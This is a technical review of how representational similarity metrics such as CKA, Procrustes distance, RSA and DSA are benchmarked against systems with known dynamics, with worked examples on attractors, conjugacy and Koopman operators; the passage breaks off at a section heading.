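# Benchmarking representational similarity metrics with test cases built from known dynamics and computations

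## What similarity metrics compare and why their scores need checking

A representational similarity metric takes the recorded activity of two neural networks and returns one number for how similar the recordings are. The networks can be artificial, biological, or one of each. Neuroscientists use these metrics to ask whether a model of vision works like the visual cortex. Machine-learning researchers use them to compare the layers of a single network, or two networks that differ only in their random starting weights. Researchers benchmark a metric by running it on systems whose similarity is already known and checking whether the score agrees.

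The neuroscientist Alex Williams, in The Transmitter's *Mind over metrics*, mentions a review that counted well over 30 methods of measuring similarity. The word "metric" is used loosely here, since some of these methods do not satisfy the mathematical definition of a distance. Some scores rise with similarity and others with difference, so the scores below are given as dissimilarities wherever possible, with 0 for identical and larger numbers for more different.

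### States, trajectories and attractors

Suppose a researcher records the activity of $p$ units (artificial or real neurons) in a network at $n$ time points. The network's representation is the $n \times p$ matrix $X$, where row $t$ holds the activity of all $p$ units at time $t$. For a network that classifies still images, each row corresponds to an input image instead of a time point.

A row is also a point in a space with one axis per unit, the state space. As the network runs, the point moves and traces a trajectory. In a recurrent neural network (RNN) each state depends on the one before it and on the current input, typically as

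$$x_{t+1} = \varphi(W x_t + U u_t + b),$$

where $u_t$ is the input, $W$, $U$ and $b$ are learned numbers, and $\varphi$ is a nonlinear function applied to each unit. With the input held constant, this rule assigns a next state to every point in state space. That assignment is the network's dynamics, and an RNN computes by means of it.

A fixed point is a state that the dynamics leave unchanged. It is a point attractor if nearby states move towards it, and a network can store a choice between two options by having one point attractor for each. A line attractor is a continuous line of fixed points, so it can hold a quantity at any value, such as the evidence gathered so far. A ring attractor is a closed loop of fixed points and can hold an angle. A limit cycle is also a closed loop, but the state keeps moving around it, as in a network that produces a rhythm. In a chaotic attractor, the state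 stays within a bounded region but never repeats itself, and two trajectories that start almost together soon separate. The usual example is the Lorenz attractor, which is produced by a system of three equations from weather modelling.

### CKA, Procrustes distance and RSA

Take two representations, $X$ with $n$ rows and $p$ columns and $Y$ with $n$ rows and $q$ columns. Row $t$ of both must come from the same moment or the same input, though the numbers of units can differ. First subtract from each column its mean. Linear centred kernel alignment (CKA) is then

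$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^{\top}X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top}X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^{\top}Y\rVert_F},$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The same number comes out of the two $n \times n$ matrices $XX^{\top}$ and $YY^{\top}$, which hold the inner product of every pair of states within one system. CKA measures how well those two matrices line up. It runs from 0 to 1, so the dissimilarity is $1-\mathrm{CKA}$.

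Procrustes distance compares the states directly, after the best rotation or reflection:

$$d(X,Y) = \min_{Q^{\top}Q = I}\ \lVert X - YQ\rVert_F .$$

The formula needs $p = q$, so when the two systems differ in dimension, the analyst first has to bring them to a common number of dimensions. Khaous and Wisniewski (2026) note in *A Better Metric Will Not Save You* that the definition does not supply that number. Many analysts also scale each matrix to unit size. Representational similarity analysis (RSA), the older method from neuroscience, lists the distances between all pairs of states within each system and correlates the two lists. According to The Transmitter article, RSA and CKA are formally equivalent once RSA includes a mean-centring step.

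Renumbering the units does not change CKA, nor does rotating, reflecting or shifting the whole cloud of states, or multiplying all activity by one constant. Procrustes distance has the same invariances if the analyst centres and scales the data first. Stretching the cloud along one direction changes both scores, whereas earlier metrics were unaffected by any invertible linear change, including stretching. According to Khaous and Wisniewski, Kornblith and colleagues, who proposed linear CKA in 2019, objected that this made trained and untrained networks appear similar.

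CKA has a separate problem with small samples. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) warns that the standard formula becomes unreliable when a matrix has many more columns than rows, as is normal for brain recordings. If two very wide matrices contain independent random numbers, the inner products between different rows become negligible beside those of each row with itself. The two $n \times n$ matrices of inner products then approach the same simple form, and CKA approaches 1 even though the two systems have nothing in common.

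### Reordering the time points

Neither formula uses the order of the rows. Here are recordings of two systems, each with two units, at four time points, followed by the same recordings with the second and third time points swapped in both systems.

| Row | X | Y | X, reordered | Y, reordered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | (2, 0) | (1, 0) | (2, 0) |
| 2 | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) | (−2, 0) |
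| 3 | (−1, 0) | (−2, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| 4 | (0, −1) | (0, −1) | (0, −1) | (0, −1) |

In the original order, $X^{\top}X$ has 2 and 2 on its diagonal, $Y^{\top}Y$ has 8 and 2, and $Y^{\top}X$ has 4 and 2, with zeros elsewhere. CKA is therefore $20/(\sqrt{8}\,\sqrt{68}) \approx 0.86$, a dissimilarity of 0.14. For Procrustes distance, the best rotation is no rotation, and the mismatch is $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$ (0.32 if each matrix is first scaled to unit size). The reordered recordings give exactly the same scores, because each matrix entry is a sum over rows and doesn't depend on their order.

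But reordering changes the dynamics. The original X makes a quarter turn around the origin at each step, so a single linear rule generates it. No linear rule can generate the reordered sequence, because a rule that sends (1, 0) to (−1, 0) must send (−1, 0) back to (1, 0), but the next state is (0, 1).

The argument holds for any reordering. Let $P$ be the matrix that permutes the rows. Then $(PY)^{\top}(PX) = Y^{\top}P^{\top}PX = Y^{\top}X$, and the same cancellation applies to the other two products in CKA. For Procrustes distance, $\lVert PX - PYQ\rVert_F = \lVert X - YQ\rVert_F$, because reordering the rows does not change the sum of squares.

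The pairing of rows does matter. Exchanging the two time points in X alone raises the CKA dissimilarity to 0.57 and the Procrustes distance to 2.77. Both metrics therefore depend on which states occurred at the same moment, but not on the order in which states occurred. *Dynamical Similarity Analysis Can Identify Compositional Dynamics Developing in RNNs* (Guilhot, Wójcik and colleagues, 2024) states that CKA and Procrustes consider only the geometric shape of an activity trace.

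### Two ways to get the wrong answer

Metrics that compare shape can fail in two ways when the question is about dynamics. *Beyond Geometry*, a 2023 conference paper by Ostrow, Eisen and colleagues, calls these failures false negatives and false positives.

In a false negative, two systems have the same dynamics but the metric scores them as different. X and Y in the table are an example. At every step, the state of Y is the state of X with its first coordinate doubled, so Y has the same dynamics as X in stretched coordinates (an example of topological conjugacy). The scores are still above zero, and they grow with the stretch. At a factor of ten, the CKA dissimilarity is 0.29. Curved distortions can raise the scores more than a plain stretch. Ostrow and colleagues note that two recordings of equivalent systems can also differ in shape just because they sampled different states.

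A false positive can occur when two systems with different dynamics trace similar shapes. Suppose system A halves its state at every step. Starting at 8, it goes through 8, 4, 2, 1 towards a point attractor at 0. System B adds each input to its state. Without input, its state stays the same, so every value is a fixed point and B has a line attractor. If B starts at 8 and receives inputs of −4, −2 and −1, it also goes through 8, 4, 2, 1. The recordings are identical, so the dissimilarity is 0. Similarly, a ring attractor can trace the same loop as a limit cycle if its input pushes the state around the ring.

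No metric, including CKA and Procrustes, could separate A from B on these recordings, because the recordings do not differ. With noise, a random perturbation dies away in A but persists in B, so the systems differ in how one state follows another. Ostrow and colleagues designed Dynamical Similarity Analysis (DSA) to use this information. It fits a linear rule for the next state of each system and compares the two rules.

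### Scores that misled

The best-known demonstration outside dynamics concerns RSA. *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis* (Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues, 2022) starts with two artificial systems whose workings were known exactly. In one, two inputs counted as similar if they lay close together, and in the other, if they pointed in the same direction from the origin. The inputs were 100 points in two clusters. When the clusters were centred at (1, 8) and (8, 1), points that were close together also pointed the same way, and the two systems produced highly correlated geometries. When the clusters were centred at (1, 1) and (8, 8), which lie far apart in the same direction, the correlation was low, even though neither system had changed.

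They then trained an image classifier, the standard convolutional network VGG-16, on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, and measured the distances between the categories in its internal representations. Next they searched for ten pixel positions whose distances on the image plane correlated above 0.90 with those internal distances, and added one marker pixel to each image at the position for its category. A second network trained on the marked images classified them perfectly but classified unmarked images near chance, which showed that it had learned to use only the pixel. On marked images, its RSA score with the ordinary network came close to the ceiling, which is roughly the score between two ordinarily trained networks. Other networks, trained with pixels in positions unrelated or inversely related to the internal distances, also relied on the pixel but had much lower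 scores.

Dujmović and colleagues also found the effect with brain data. They used recordings from the inferior temporal cortex of macaques, an area involved in recognising objects, with 3,200 images in eight categories and a marker patch of 5 by 5 pixels. Networks that relied entirely on the patch matched the RSA score of a network pre-trained on a large set of natural photographs. The researchers had tuned the patch positions to the monkeys' own data, which is open to the objection that this does not happen in nature. Their last study partly answers this objection. It used human brain data and placed the pixels only by the hierarchy of the categories (animate ones near each other, faces nearer to faces than to bodies). The networks that relied on these pixels again scored as well as a normally trained one.

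The pixel was highly relevant to the network that used it, although Guilhot and colleagues cite these experiments as evidence that metrics can respond to representations that are not computationally relevant to the system. RSA also measured the geometry correctly, since the two geometries were alike. The mistake would be to infer similar mechanisms from similar geometry, and Dujmović and colleagues criticize that inference rather than RSA itself. They concede that they have not shown that such confounds affect existing datasets. A reader who holds that a representation is just its geometry could accept all the results and deny that the networks represent the images differently, but would still have to accept that the score changes with the test images.

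A 2026 study by Khaous and Wisniewski suggests that this dependence on inputs is serious. It compared 27 representations of speech across fifteen languages, using vowels because acoustics provides an arrangement of vowel categories that is independent of the networks. Pre-trained speech models had an advantage of 0.0545 over simple spectral features, but changing which vowel categories were compared, while keeping their number fixed, moved this gap by 0.146 on average. By contrast, RSA, CKA and Procrustes agreed on the gap's sign and order of magnitude.

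### Does the choice of metric change the conclusion?

Soni and colleagues argued in 2024 that the choice of metric matters when comparing models with brains. *Contravariance Theory* (Yamins and Nayebi, 2026) reports how strongly scores from different metrics correlate across a collection of models. Scores from ridge regression, which predicts each neuron from a weighted sum of model units, correlated with RSA scores at 0.73 and with CKA scores at 0.67. RSA and CKA had the lowest correlation, 0.64, even though their definitions are nearly the same, so the centring step and the choice of distance in RSA evidently matter in practice. Squaring these correlations shows that any two of the metrics share between about 41 and 53 per cent of the variation among models, so two metrics can easily rank the same models differently.

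Published conclusions do conflict in this way. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* contrasts results from RSA with those from Brain-Score, a benchmark that scores models against brain data. On Brain-Score, better image classifiers looked more brain-like, up to a plateau. One RSA study found no significant gain from larger models or different architectures, and another found that more complex models matched neural activity less well. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the metric, because one of the RSA studies used human similarity judgements instead of brain recordings.

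However, CKA and RSA gave similar results in *Shared representations in brains and models reveal a two-route cortical organization* (2025), a study of how people view scenes. The main finding, two separate processing streams, held when the researchers replaced RSA with CKA. Brain regions' scores correlated at 0.91 across the two metrics, though CKA raised the scores of one higher visual region and lowered those of early visual areas. This doesn't contradict the 0.64 from Soni and colleagues, because they compared models rather than brain regions.

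Yamins and Nayebi offer the most ambitious reply, a set of theorems implying that the choice of metric should matter little when the task is hard. They measure a task's hardness by how many nonlinear units it forces a layer to use. The theorems concern two networks without redundant units that solve a sufficiently hard task. If a linear map plus a shift carries one network's activity onto the other's at two adjacent layers, then the individual units at the earlier layer must also match, up to scale, so similarity by a loose criterion implies similarity by a strict one.

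This guarantee does not cover RSA and CKA in their usual form, because duplicated units change their scores. In the table above, if X had four identical copies of its first unit, its inner products would equal those of Y, so CKA cannot distinguish three redundant copies from a doubling of activity. Yamins and Nayebi suggest that such duplicates, or uneven sampling of neurons, could explain the imperfect correlations that Soni and colleagues found. Their theory also predicts that ridge regression should track behaviour better than RSA and CKA among high-performing networks. *Evaluating Representational Similarity Measures from the Lens of Functional Correspondence* (2024) found the opposite, which Yamins and Nayebi attribute to the many random, poorly performing networks in that comparison. They leave the decisive test to future work, along with the question of whether real brains and trained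 networks are free enough of redundancy for the theorems to apply.

Even when metrics agree, they can all miss a difference in how networks are organised. In *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026) trained small networks to recognise handwritten digits, some with an extra training term that pulled units into groups specialised for one digit each. Accuracy stayed near 98.5 per cent. Over 20 random seeds, similarity by RSA was 0.958 for the ordinary networks and 0.961 for the grouped ones. CKA was 0.976 for both, and a Procrustes score went from 0.950 to 0.941, which was not a significant change. A measure of how the units themselves were organised fell from 0.958 to 0.502. The grouped networks also did somewhat worse on heavily blurred digits, with 28.2 per cent correct against 31.8. The three metrics ignore rotations of state space by design,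 and much of what distinguishes one arrangement of units from another disappears under a rotation, so whether they failed here depends on what they were meant to compare.

### No answer key

*Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (2024) notes the lack of clear guidelines for interpreting similarity scores, and *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms* (2025) finds little consensus on the correct method for comparing models with brains. Both problems arise because nobody knows the correct score for two trained networks, or for a network and a brain. If CKA and Procrustes distance rank the same pair differently, a researcher can compare the metrics with each other or check how stable each one is, but cannot tell which is wrong. For this reason, Guilhot and colleagues built test cases from simulated attractors and from recurrent networks whose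 way of solving a task other researchers had already worked out.

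## Deciding which systems should count as the same

Every test case has an expected answer, such as that two systems should score 0, or that one pair should score lower than another. The researcher has to decide on that answer before running any metric, and it depends on which differences between systems count. For example, the earlier pair with the doubled coordinate should score 0 if the researcher is interested in dynamics, but not if they are interested in geometry. In *Beyond DSA*, Godara, Tay and Mattar (2026) argue that researchers should say in what sense two systems are meant to be the same before asking how similar they are.

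### Four notions of sameness

The strictest geometric notion of sameness is equal shape. Two systems have the same shape if some rotation or reflection, plus a shift, maps the states of one onto those of the other. Procrustes distance measures how far two systems are from having the same shape.

Topological conjugacy concerns the rule that produces the states. Let $f$ give the next state of the first system and $g$ the next state of the second. The systems are conjugate if there is an invertible relabelling $h$, continuous in both directions, such that

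$$h \circ f = g \circ h, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad h(f(x)) = g(h(x)) \ \text{ for every state } x.$$

Taking one step in the first system and then relabelling leads to the same state as relabelling first and then taking one step in the second. The same holds for two steps, since $h(f(f(x))) = g(h(f(x))) = g(g(h(x)))$, and therefore for whole trajectories. If $x$ is a fixed point of $f$, then $g(h(x)) = h(x)$, so $h(x)$ is a fixed point of $g$. This distinguishes the two systems in the earlier false positive, because the one that halves its state has a single fixed point and the one that adds up its inputs has a line of them.

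Conjugacy is looser than it may look. Take $f(x) = x/2$ and relabel with $h(x) = x^3$. Then $h(f(x)) = x^3/8$, so the matching rule is $g(y) = y/8$. A system that halves its state at every step is conjugate to one that divides it by eight, although the second approaches 0 much faster. A researcher who wants these two to differ can require both $h$ and its inverse to be smooth. Differentiating the conjugacy equation at the fixed point then gives $h'(0)\,f'(0) = g'(0)\,h'(0)$, so the two rules must have the same slope there, and 1/2 is not 1/8. (The cube fails the requirement because its inverse, the cube root, has infinite slope at 0.)

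For systems that run in continuous time, write $\varphi^t(x)$ for the state that the first system reaches from $x$ after $t$ seconds, and $\psi^t$ for the same in the second system. Conjugacy now requires $h(\varphi^t(x)) = \psi^t(h(x))$ at every $t$, so the two systems must keep the same time. A weaker notion, topological equivalence, drops this demand. In the definition that *Out-of-Domain Generalization in Dynamical Systems Reconstruction* (2024) uses,

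$$h(\varphi^{t}(x)) = \psi^{\tau(x,t)}(h(x)),$$

where $\tau$ is a rescaled time that always increases with $t$. The relabelling carries each orbit (the full path through a state) onto an orbit and preserves the direction of travel, but the speed along the orbit can differ. *Topological Out-of-Domain Generalization in Dynamical Systems Reconstruction* (2026) treats conjugacy as the special case in which $\tau(x,t) = t$. Equivalent systems still share a good deal. Prishlyak (2026), in *Algorithms and Topological Invariants for Dynamic Systems. IV*, recalls the standard theorem that the relabelling takes fixed points to fixed points, closed orbits to closed orbits, and the set that a trajectory approaches to the corresponding set in the other system.

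Chen, Vedovati and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Dynamical Models Through Diffeomorphic Vector Field Alignment*, use a smooth version of the same idea. If $F(x)$ and $G(y)$ are the velocities of the two systems at each state, they require

$$\frac{\partial h}{\partial x}\,F(x) = c(x)\,G(h(x)), \qquad c(x) > 0.$$

After the change of coordinates, the velocities must point in the same direction everywhere, while the factor $c(x)$ absorbs any difference in speed.

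Under the last notion, equal input-output behaviour, two systems count as the same if they produce the same outputs for the same inputs, regardless of their internal states and dynamics. None of the other notions guarantees this, because two systems with conjugate dynamics can read their outputs from different parts of the state.

### Two systems on one ring

Suppose two systems circle the same ring in the same direction. The first completes a lap in 1 second and the second in 2 seconds:

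$$x(t) = (\cos 2\pi t,\ \sin 2\pi t), \qquad y(t) = (\cos \pi t,\ \sin \pi t).$$

The two systems have the same shape, since both visit every point of the same circle. They also have the same orbits. With $h$ as the identity and $\tau = 2t$, the second system takes twice as long to reach each state that the first reaches, and $c(x) = 2$ everywhere in the velocity formula.

But they are not conjugate. After exactly 1 second the first system is back where it started, so $\varphi^1(x) = x$. If a conjugacy $h$ existed, then $h(x) = h(\varphi^1(x)) = \psi^1(h(x))$, so the second system would also be back where it started after 1 second. But it is on the opposite side of the ring at that time, so no conjugacy exists. The same argument works for any two different periods, and Prishlyak uses the fact that conjugacy preserves periods to show why it is a much stronger relation than equivalence.

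Whether the two systems have the same input-output behaviour depends on what counts as the output. If each system emits a pulse once per lap, one pulses twice as often as the other, but they are indistinguishable if the output is only the distance from the centre of the ring.

| Notion | The ring pair | A metric should ignore | A metric should respond to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shape | Same | Rotation, reflection, shift, speed | Stretching and bending |
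| Conjugacy | Different | Stretching and bending | Attractor types, direction, timing |
| Equal orbits | Same | Stretching, bending, speed | Attractor types, direction |
| Equal input-output behaviour | Depends on the output | Everything internal | Outputs |

A metric built for one notion of sameness may measure another in practice, depending on how the analyst prepares the data. Suppose the analyst records both systems every quarter of a second for 2 seconds, taking eight samples of each. The first system makes a quarter turn between samples and the second an eighth of a turn. Every entry of $Y^{\top}X$ is then zero, so the CKA dissimilarity and the Procrustes distance between the unit-sized matrices both reach their maximum values, 1 and $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$. If the analyst instead records each system at eight evenly spaced points of one lap, the rows are identical and both scores are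 0. The two metrics therefore show that the rings have the same shape only when the rows pair equal positions on the lap rather than equal clock times. An analyst who stretches every lap to a common length has chosen to ignore speed before computing either metric.

Researchers disagree about whether two systems that differ only in speed should count as the same. Chen and colleagues hold that systems with matching orbits have qualitatively the same dynamics and therefore implement the same mechanism, and their alignment method ignores speed by default. Guilhot and colleagues describe metrics for dynamics as capturing both whether a system moves from one state to another and how fast it does so. Ignoring speed suits a network that settles on one of two choices, since a slower network with the same attractors decides in the same way. It suits a timing network less well, because a network that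 is supposed to tap once a second fails the task if it takes 2 seconds to circle its ring.

### Where a known answer can come from

Researchers can get a known answer for checking a metric in four ways, and the most secure is to write the systems' equations themselves. For any rule $f$ and any suitable relabelling $h$, the rule $g = h \circ f \circ h^{-1}$ is conjugate to $f$ by construction. A metric of conjugacy should give that pair exactly 0, and Godara and colleagues use such pairs to test DSA and a conjugacy-based alternative of their own. But conjugacy is all-or-nothing, so its definition, $h \circ f = g \circ h$, doesn't determine whether a non-conjugate pair should score 0.2 or 0.8. To draw quantitative predictions from simulated attractors, Guilhot and colleagues need a further assumption about how the score should change as attractors are mixed. This approach also assumes that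 the recordings cover enough of the state space to reveal the dynamics, and that the simulated systems behave like trained networks.

To reverse engineer a trained network, a researcher locates its fixed points, examines the motion around each, and works out how the network solves its task. The result is usually a label for whether two networks use the same mechanism, and sometimes an order. Its reliability depends on how well the search finds the fixed points. Simulating the network forwards finds attractors, but Chen and colleagues point out that it misses saddles, which attract states from some directions and repel them in others, because almost no starting state ends up at one. Saddles can matter a great deal in models of decision-making, for example, where they help produce the winner-take-all competition between options. Solving directly for states with zero velocity can find saddles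 too, but such methods usually scale badly to large networks, and Chen and colleagues note that two of them found rather different sets of fixed points.

Controlling the training history lets researchers predict which networks should be more similar. If one network learned more of a task's components than another before training on the full task, a researcher may predict that its dynamics will be closer to those of a network that learned the full task directly. Guilhot and colleagues make ordinal predictions of this kind. They assume that a network's activity reflects what it learned earlier, but training can always produce a solution that nobody intended.

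The remaining source is behaviour. If two networks make different errors, their representations presumably differ too, so measured dissimilarity should rise with the difference in behaviour. This gives only a correlation, which will be imperfect even for a good metric because representations can differ in many ways that a single behavioural measure misses. Behaviour may also differ because of the final readout, which comes after the representations being compared.

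One could define dissimilarity as the difference in behaviour, without using a similarity metric. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) object in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* that a small set of behavioural tests may miss some differences between representations. A metric computed from the activity could reveal a difference that nobody had thought to test for.

### Sensitivity and specificity

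Ding and colleagues nevertheless judged metrics against behaviour. By analogy with statistical tests, they wanted a metric to respond to changes that affect what a network can do (sensitivity) and ignore changes that don't (specificity). They compared CKA, Procrustes distance and projection-weighted canonical correlation analysis (PWCCA), which finds the directions in two representations along which activity is most strongly correlated and takes a weighted average of those correlations.

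The first test of specificity used pairs of 12-layer BERT language models that differed only in their random starting weights. Corresponding layers of the two models should be close. PWCCA placed the two seventh layers further apart than the seventh layer was from any other layer of its own network. CKA did better and distinguished the seventh layer of the second network from the fourth or tenth layer of the first. Procrustes distance distinguished layers only once they were four or five apart.

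To test sensitivity, they deleted a layer's principal components (the directions along which activity varies, ranked by how much it varies), starting with the smallest. They counted the damage as detected once the score exceeded the typical score between networks trained from two random seeds. They also measured how accurately a simple classifier could read a sentence's sentiment from what was left of the last layer. Accuracy was 80 per cent before any deletion, and chance was 50 per cent. PWCCA detected the damage after about 55 per cent of the components were deleted, when accuracy had fallen to 75 per cent. Procrustes distance detected it at about 85 per cent deletion, when accuracy was 70 per cent, and CKA at 97 per cent deletion, when accuracy was 63 per cent.

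CKA is slow to respond because it uses the squares of the singular values, which measure how much a representation varies along each direction, so the largest dominate. If a representation has two directions with singular values 10 and 1, deleting the second produces a CKA dissimilarity of only 0.00005. The squared Procrustes distance, after scaling both matrices to unit size, is 0.0099 on a scale from 0 to 2, which is still small but about 200 times larger. Measures based on canonical correlation have the opposite weakness, because they ignore the singular values as long as none is zero.

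To test the metrics quantitatively, Ding and colleagues used the best-performing representation in a set as the reference. For every other representation, they computed its difference in performance from the reference and its dissimilarity to the reference, then correlated the two rankings. The table gives these rank correlations (Spearman's ρ, where 1 is perfect agreement). PWCCA is missing from the image rows because it cannot be computed when there are fewer inputs than dimensions.

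| What varied | Performance measure | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed and layer, text | Matching questions with answers | 0.862 | 0.876 | 0.763 |
| Seed and layer, text | Sentiment | 0.890 | 0.905 | 0.829 |
| Seed and deleted components, text | Sentiment | 0.860 | 0.751 | 0.870 |
| Fine-tuning seed, text | Sentence pairs that punish reliance on shared words | 0.551 | 0.462 | 0.568 |
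| Both training seeds, text | Antonyms | 0.243 | 0.227 | 0.204 |
| Both training seeds, text | Numbers | 0.071 | 0.122 | 0.031 |
| Seed and layer, images | CIFAR-100 categories | 0.485 | 0.507 | – |
| Seed and layer, images | House numbers | 0.363 | 0.372 | – |
| Seed, images | Corrupted images | 0.060 | 0.041 | – |

CKA performs best where depth matters, and PWCCA performs best where components are missing. Procrustes distance is usually close to the best, which is why Ding and colleagues recommended it as a foundation for new measures. The fourth row also undermines the first test of specificity. Its 100 models differed only in the random seed of their last training stage, but their accuracy on the difficult sentence pairs ranged from 0 to nearly 60 per cent, and all three metrics tracked some of this variation. Treating every response to a random seed as a fault would therefore penalise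 a metric for detecting a real difference.

No metric achieved a high correlation on the antonym, number and corrupted-image tests, which Ding and colleagues published as a challenge set. Khandaita and Gerken (2026), in *From Layers to Networks*, have since clearly improved the scores on two of these tests, though both remain low. Their variant of CKA, which combines several layers of each network before comparing the networks, reached 0.41 on antonyms and 0.20 on numbers. (Their table labels the two kinds of rank correlation the other way round from Ding and colleagues. The figures given here are the ones comparable with the table above.)

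### Six tests for 24 measures

In a larger benchmark, *ReSi*, Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2024) compared 24 similarity measures on 14 network architectures and seven datasets, covering graphs (data made of linked nodes), language and images. They distinguish two ways of deciding which systems should count as the same, which they call grounding by prediction and grounding by design.

Grounding by prediction compares representational similarity with differences in the models' behaviour. For each dataset, the researchers trained ten models that differed only in their random seeds, which gives 45 pairs. The first test correlates the similarity of each pair with the difference in their accuracy, and the second correlates it with the difference in their individual outputs. The second test is finer because two models can both score 90 per cent but fail on different inputs.

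Grounding by design uses four tests. The first three group models by how they were trained, and two models from the same group should be more similar than two from different groups. One test groups models by the share of training labels that the researchers replaced with random ones, from none to all. Another groups them by how reliably an artificial shortcut feature in the training data predicted the label, and a third by how heavily the researchers altered the training inputs to make the models robust. The fourth test compares layers within one network, where layers close together should be more similar than layers far apart. All four tests specify only how similarity scores should be ordered, so they don't require a correct value for each score.

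No measure ranked first in all three domains. CKA ranked first for language, eighth for images and eleventh for graphs. The best overall measure for images was Jaccard similarity, a little-used measure that checks whether each input has the same nearest neighbours in both representations. Neighbour-based measures also did well on graphs. Procrustes distance always ranked in the top half, while RSA generally did not stand out.

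The results for single models are just as uneven. PWCCA ordered the layers of one graph network and of BERT perfectly, with a correlation of 1.00, but its correlation for ResNet18, an image classifier, was only 0.11. In the shortcut test, CKA separated the groups perfectly for the graph network and ResNet18 (1.00), but scored 0.38 for BERT, where no measure exceeded 0.64. No measure tracked differences in accuracy closely, and the highest correlations for the same three models were 0.42, 0.35 and 0.36.

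Data preparation mattered as much as the formula. Two of the 24 measures are versions of Procrustes distance that differ only in whether each matrix is first scaled to unit size. On the test with random labels, the unscaled version separated the BERT models well, scoring 0.86 to the scaled version's 0.49. On the graph network, the scaled version scored 0.63 for tracking differences in output, while the unscaled version scored −0.18. Scaling discards the overall magnitude of the activity, which evidently helped separate the BERT models but interfered with the comparison on the graph network.

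Khandaita and Gerken's multi-layer measures beat all 24 on several of the prediction tests. Their largest gain was in tracking the outputs of SmolLM2, a small language model, where the correlation rose from 0.57 to 0.74. On two image networks a different variant led by only 0.02, too little to mean much with 45 pairs drawn from ten models. The results on graphs were mixed. The best choice of layers also depended on the test. Layers from throughout the network worked best for accuracy and the deepest layers for individual outputs, so a user without known answers to check against would not know which to pick.

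Klabunde and colleagues used each model's performance to check that training had produced the intended behaviour. They acknowledge that this doesn't fully control what a model learns, and that two models with identical behaviour could still work differently internally. The benchmark would penalise a measure for correctly detecting such a difference.

### Why static benchmarks leave dynamics open

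Both benchmarks give each network a set of separate sentences, images or graph nodes. The rows of the resulting matrices have no natural order, so the tests cannot show whether a metric detects how one state leads to the next. Chen and colleagues point out that RSA and related methods treat samples as independent, which is reasonable for separate images but not for successive states. They grant that these methods can still detect some temporal structure when they compare trials moment by moment, as happened with the rings recorded by clock time.

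The answers used in static benchmarks can also be wrong for dynamics. Procrustes distance did well in the tests of Ding and colleagues partly because it is sensitive to stretching, which also caused its false negative on the doubled coordinate. Canonical correlation is insensitive to stretching. Ding and colleagues suggest this as a reason for its poor specificity, but it is an advantage when testing whether two systems are conjugate. A researcher who chose the strongest all-round metric from a static benchmark could therefore end up with one that fails on the simplest conjugate pair.

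Behaviour alone cannot settle which systems should count as the same. We cannot tell from accuracy at the end of a trial whether a network held its answer in a point attractor or let it drift slowly along a line, because both may be accurate over a short delay. Guilhot and colleagues carry over two methods from the static benchmarks to recurrent networks, using groups with a known order and relating scores to behaviour.

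### One best metric or a guide to many

Ding and colleagues ask which measure, if any, researchers should believe, and they regard a good metric as one that correlates consistently with many kinds of behaviour. On this view, a benchmark compares metrics to find one that people can use by default. One practical reason to want a default is that a researcher who is free to choose among dozens of metrics can pick the one that gives the preferred result.

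Klabunde and colleagues conclude instead that the choice should depend on the task, and that some tasks may need specialised measures. Guilhot and colleagues set out to identify the most reliable metric, but they also liken metrics to specialised statistical tests, each suited only to some contexts.

No metric of dynamical similarity can be best for every purpose, because a metric of equal orbits must score the 1-second and 2-second rings 0, while a metric of conjugacy must score them above 0. Once a researcher has chosen a notion of sameness, metrics that share it can be ranked by how close they come to the correct answer. A study of timing should compare only metrics that separate the two rings. In a study of which attractors a network has formed, separating them would be a false negative.

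## Setting up the metrics that compare dynamics

A metric of dynamics needs a description of how each system moves from one state to the next and a way to compare two such descriptions. In DSA, the analyst fits a matrix to each system's recorded activity, then finds the rotation or reflection that brings the two matrices closest together. fastDSA and InputDSA change parts of this procedure. DFORM, the alignment method of Chen and colleagues, uses the systems' equations instead of recordings.

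### The Koopman operator

A matrix describes linear dynamics exactly, but recurrent networks are nonlinear. Koopman theory, which dates from 1931, gets around this by following measurements of the state rather than the state itself. Take the system

$$x_{t+1} = 0.9\,x_t, \qquad y_{t+1} = 0.5\,y_t + x_t^2 .$$

No 2 × 2 matrix can produce the squared term. But suppose we also measure $z = x^2$. Then $z_{t+1} = (0.9\,x_t)^2 = 0.81\,z_t$, and the three measurements together follow a linear rule:

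$$\begin{pmatrix} x_{t+1}\\ y_{t+1}\\ z_{t+1}\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.9 & 0 & 0\\ 0 & 0.5 & 1\\ 0 & 0 & 0.81\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} x_t\\ y_t\\ z_t\end{pmatrix}.$$

The Koopman operator does this for every possible measurement at once. It turns a measurement $m(x)$ into its value one step later, $m(f(x))$. The operator is linear whatever $f$ is, because adding two measurements and then taking a step gives the same result as taking the step first and then adding. Most nonlinear systems have no finite list of measurements like $x$, $y$ and $z$ here, where each one's next value is a linear combination of the current values, so any matrix is only an approximation.

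The operator is useful for comparing systems because of its eigenvalues. Suppose some measurement $m$ of the second system simply shrinks or grows by a factor $\lambda$ at each step, so that $m(g(y)) = \lambda\,m(y)$. If the systems are conjugate, with $h \circ f = g \circ h$, then

$$m(h(f(x))) = m(g(h(x))) = \lambda\,m(h(x)).$$

The first system therefore also has a measurement, $m \circ h$, that changes by the factor $\lambda$. Conjugate systems share all their Koopman eigenvalues, but their finite approximations may not. The earlier rules $x/2$ and $y/8$ are conjugate, yet fitting each with a single number gives 0.5 and 0.125. The second system also has the eigenvalue 0.5, but only for the measurement $y^{1/3}$, which the fit leaves out.

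### Delayed copies of the activity

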